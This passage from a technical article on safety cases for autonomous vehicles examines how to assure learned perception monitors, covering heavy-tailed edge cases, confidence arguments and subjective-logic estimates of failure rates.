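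In the first example, there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles. The developers see each kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. In the second, there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles. The test reveals only about 1% of them, so even if the developers fix every one they saw, the average distance between surprises rises only from 1 million to 1.01 million miles. In his post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman warns that such a distribution could make it impossible to rely on test driving and fixing each failure as it appears.

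This is the best reason for having a monitor, since it might flag a surprise that nobody has fixed. The heavy tail also makes this hard, but not impossible, to show. In the second example, the roughly 1,000 surprises that occur during the test are a fair sample of those the car will meet later. If the monitor flags 900 of them, developers can expect it to flag about 90% of the surprises they haven't seen.

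Collecting 300 surprises on the road would take about 300 million miles. A team could stage 300 strange objects of its own choosing on a test track within weeks. Somebody also has to find the road surprises that the monitor missed, because a detection rate estimated only from flagged surprises would always be 100%.

In a later article, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman calls remote assistance "the unlikely hero" of such cases, but wants the industry to take its effectiveness more seriously. A remote operator can help with a surprise that no engineer foresaw. But if the car calls for help only after its monitor raises a flag, it won't call when the monitor misses a perception failure.

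### Assurance of the monitor

A learned monitor needs a safety case for much the same reasons as the network it monitors. Sicking and colleagues point out that an image network's inputs can have millions of dimensions, which makes exhaustive testing practically impossible, and that the same is true of learned uncertainty estimators. A second monitor to check the first would also need a safety case, and so on.

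This regress is less serious than it looks, because the monitor can have an easier target than the network. If the network is wrong on 10% of novel inputs and the limit for silent failures is 2%, the monitor has to flag 80% of the errors. Flagging all of 14 independent errors would show this with 95% confidence. Without a monitor, the network would have to process all of 149 novel inputs correctly to show with the same confidence that it met the 2% limit. But the 14 errors have to be representative, so doubt about whether the sample matches the population remains at every level of the regress.

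One way to end the regress is to use a monitor simple enough to verify by conventional means. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* describes this as a common engineering approach, in which only the simpler part of the system needs a high level of trust. The simplest monitor in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) compares the distances measured by lidar and by a stereo camera. Such a monitor shares no training data or features with the perception network, though it may share a camera.

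*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes the limited performance of verifiable monitors as a major bottleneck in systems that pair them with machine learning. It lets the monitor use the learned component's outputs, which such designs normally prohibit, and derives formal conditions under which this preserves safety. A developer who adopts this approach should include a separate goal in the safety case for showing that these conditions hold, because if they don't, an error in the network could also mislead the monitor.

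A narrower claim also helps. If the claim is that the monitor reduces the risk from fog, testers can sample missed pedestrians in fog with visibility below 150 metres, so assessors have less reason to doubt that the sample is representative.

Explicit checks on the operational design domain, such as limits on position, speed or rainfall, avoid the sampling problem because engineers can verify them without any unknown inputs. They keep the car within the conditions that the rest of the evidence covers.

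Finally, a monitor's flags can help correct the safety case after release. Hodge and colleagues want the system to log any violation of its requirements that would invalidate the case. They also want an update strategy that covers what to do immediately after an alert, how to assess its impact and how to fix the cause. Even a mediocre monitor is useful for this. If a safety case assumes one unfamiliar obstacle every 100,000 km and the monitor correctly flags ten over that distance, the assumption is probably wrong, however many others it missed. A lack of flags would be much weaker evidence that the assumption is right.

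### Confidence arguments

All these doubts need a place in the safety case. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) separates the *risk argument*, which explains how the design reduces risk, from the *confidence argument*, which gives reasons to trust the risk argument. The claim that the monitor flags the error and the car slows down belongs in the risk argument, while the claim that the test images were new to the monitor's developers belongs in the confidence argument.

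In a GSN diagram, engineers can mark an assertion with an *assurance claim point*, which refers to a separate argument for trusting that assertion. For a monitor, the obvious place for one is the link between its test results and F2. The separate argument would cover the test population, the labels and the monitor's dependence on the network. This keeps the main diagram readable, but it could move the weakest part of the case to an appendix that few people read.

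Loba and colleagues also ask for a soundness argument about the methods used to find weaknesses, such as independent reviews and *defeaters*, which are statements that would undermine a claim. *Can you trust your ML metrics?* (Herd and Burton, 2024) describes an earlier method that scores a claim by the share of its defeaters that engineers have eliminated. If they eliminate three out of five, the score is 3/5, but this does not mean the claim is 60% likely to be true. For a monitor, a score of 4/5 could mean that engineers have settled four minor doubts but left open whether the test images resemble real road scenes.

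In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) assess confidence from four perspectives: logical soundness, probability, deliberate challenge and the risks that remain. Checking logical soundness would expose gaps that a probability alone could hide, like the one Cheng and colleagues found in their argument about pedestrians. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) add a method for calculating the probability from how the argument divides its claims.

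### Estimates with subjective logic

According to Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024), it is often unclear how machine-learning metrics relate to safety requirements, or how much confidence they justify. The group uses *subjective logic*, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, adding up to 1. After *r* successes and *s* failures,

b = r ÷ (r + s + 2)

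d = s ÷ (r + s + 2)

u = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

Herd and Burton trained a network on German traffic signs, and it recognised 470 of 480 construction signs, or 98%. This gives a belief of 0.975, a disbelief of 0.021 and an uncertainty of 0.004. The corresponding 95% interval for the true recognition rate is 95.6% to 99.1%.

They then *discount* the opinion by their trust in other evidence. If the belief in that evidence is *t*, they multiply *b* and *d* by *t* and add the amount removed to *u*. Discounting for imperfect calibration lowered the bottom of the interval to 94%, and they recommend that a safety engineer assume no more than that. The data also have to cover the combinations of conditions in the ODD, such as rain at night. The bottom of the interval was 91% when the data covered 99% of the combinations, and 70% when they covered 90%.

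The adjustment for sample size is standard statistics. The discount for calibration is harder to justify, because temperature scaling can change calibration without changing the share of signs the network recognises. Herd and Burton themselves call for empirical work on how well the discounted figures match the actual statistical uncertainty.

The same calculation is useful for a monitor if readers treat it as a record of judgements. A monitor that flags all 300 of 300 novel inputs earns a belief of 0.993. If an assessor's belief that those inputs represent the road is 0.7, the discounted belief is just under 0.7 and the uncertainty is about 0.3. More tests of the same kind could never raise the belief above 0.7. The calculation shows how much the result depends on the assessor's figure, but not whether that figure was reasonable.

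The group's latest work (Herd, Kelly and Trapp 2026, in *CUBICS*) replaces the single failure rate with a separate opinion for each situation in the ODD. For example, three conditions with two values each (rain or no rain, strong or light wind, day or night) give eight situations. While the car drives, the component can run in *shadow mode*, which records its outputs without using them to control anything. If the software assigns a 70% probability to rain, a missed pedestrian counts as 0.7 of a failure in rain and 0.3 of a failure in dry weather. An overall estimate weights each situation by how often it is likely to occur.

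Herd and colleagues applied this to a YOLOv12 object detector trained on BDD100K. For detecting people, the separate opinions showed situations where the detector performed poorly and gaps in the data that a single failure rate hid. For example, if a detector missed 50 of 9,900 pedestrians by day and 20 of 100 on rainy nights, its overall miss rate would be 0.7%, even though it missed 20% on rainy nights. If it had encountered only three pedestrians in snow and detected them all, the uncertainty for snow would still be 2 ÷ 5, or 0.4.

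Like uncertainty wrappers, this method would treat an overturned trailer on a clear day as an ordinary clear day. The number of situations also grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten conditions with three values each would give 59,049 situations, most with hardly any data. And the method combines the conditions as if they were independent, although rain and strong wind often occur together.

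Herd and colleagues evaluate one component at a time and leave combining several components to future work. Combining a network with its monitor would require accounting for the dependence between their failures. A developer could avoid this problem by treating the two as a single component that fails whenever the network makes an error and the monitor doesn't flag it. The opinions would then describe these silent failures directly, and the developer would not have to assume that the network and the monitor fail independently.
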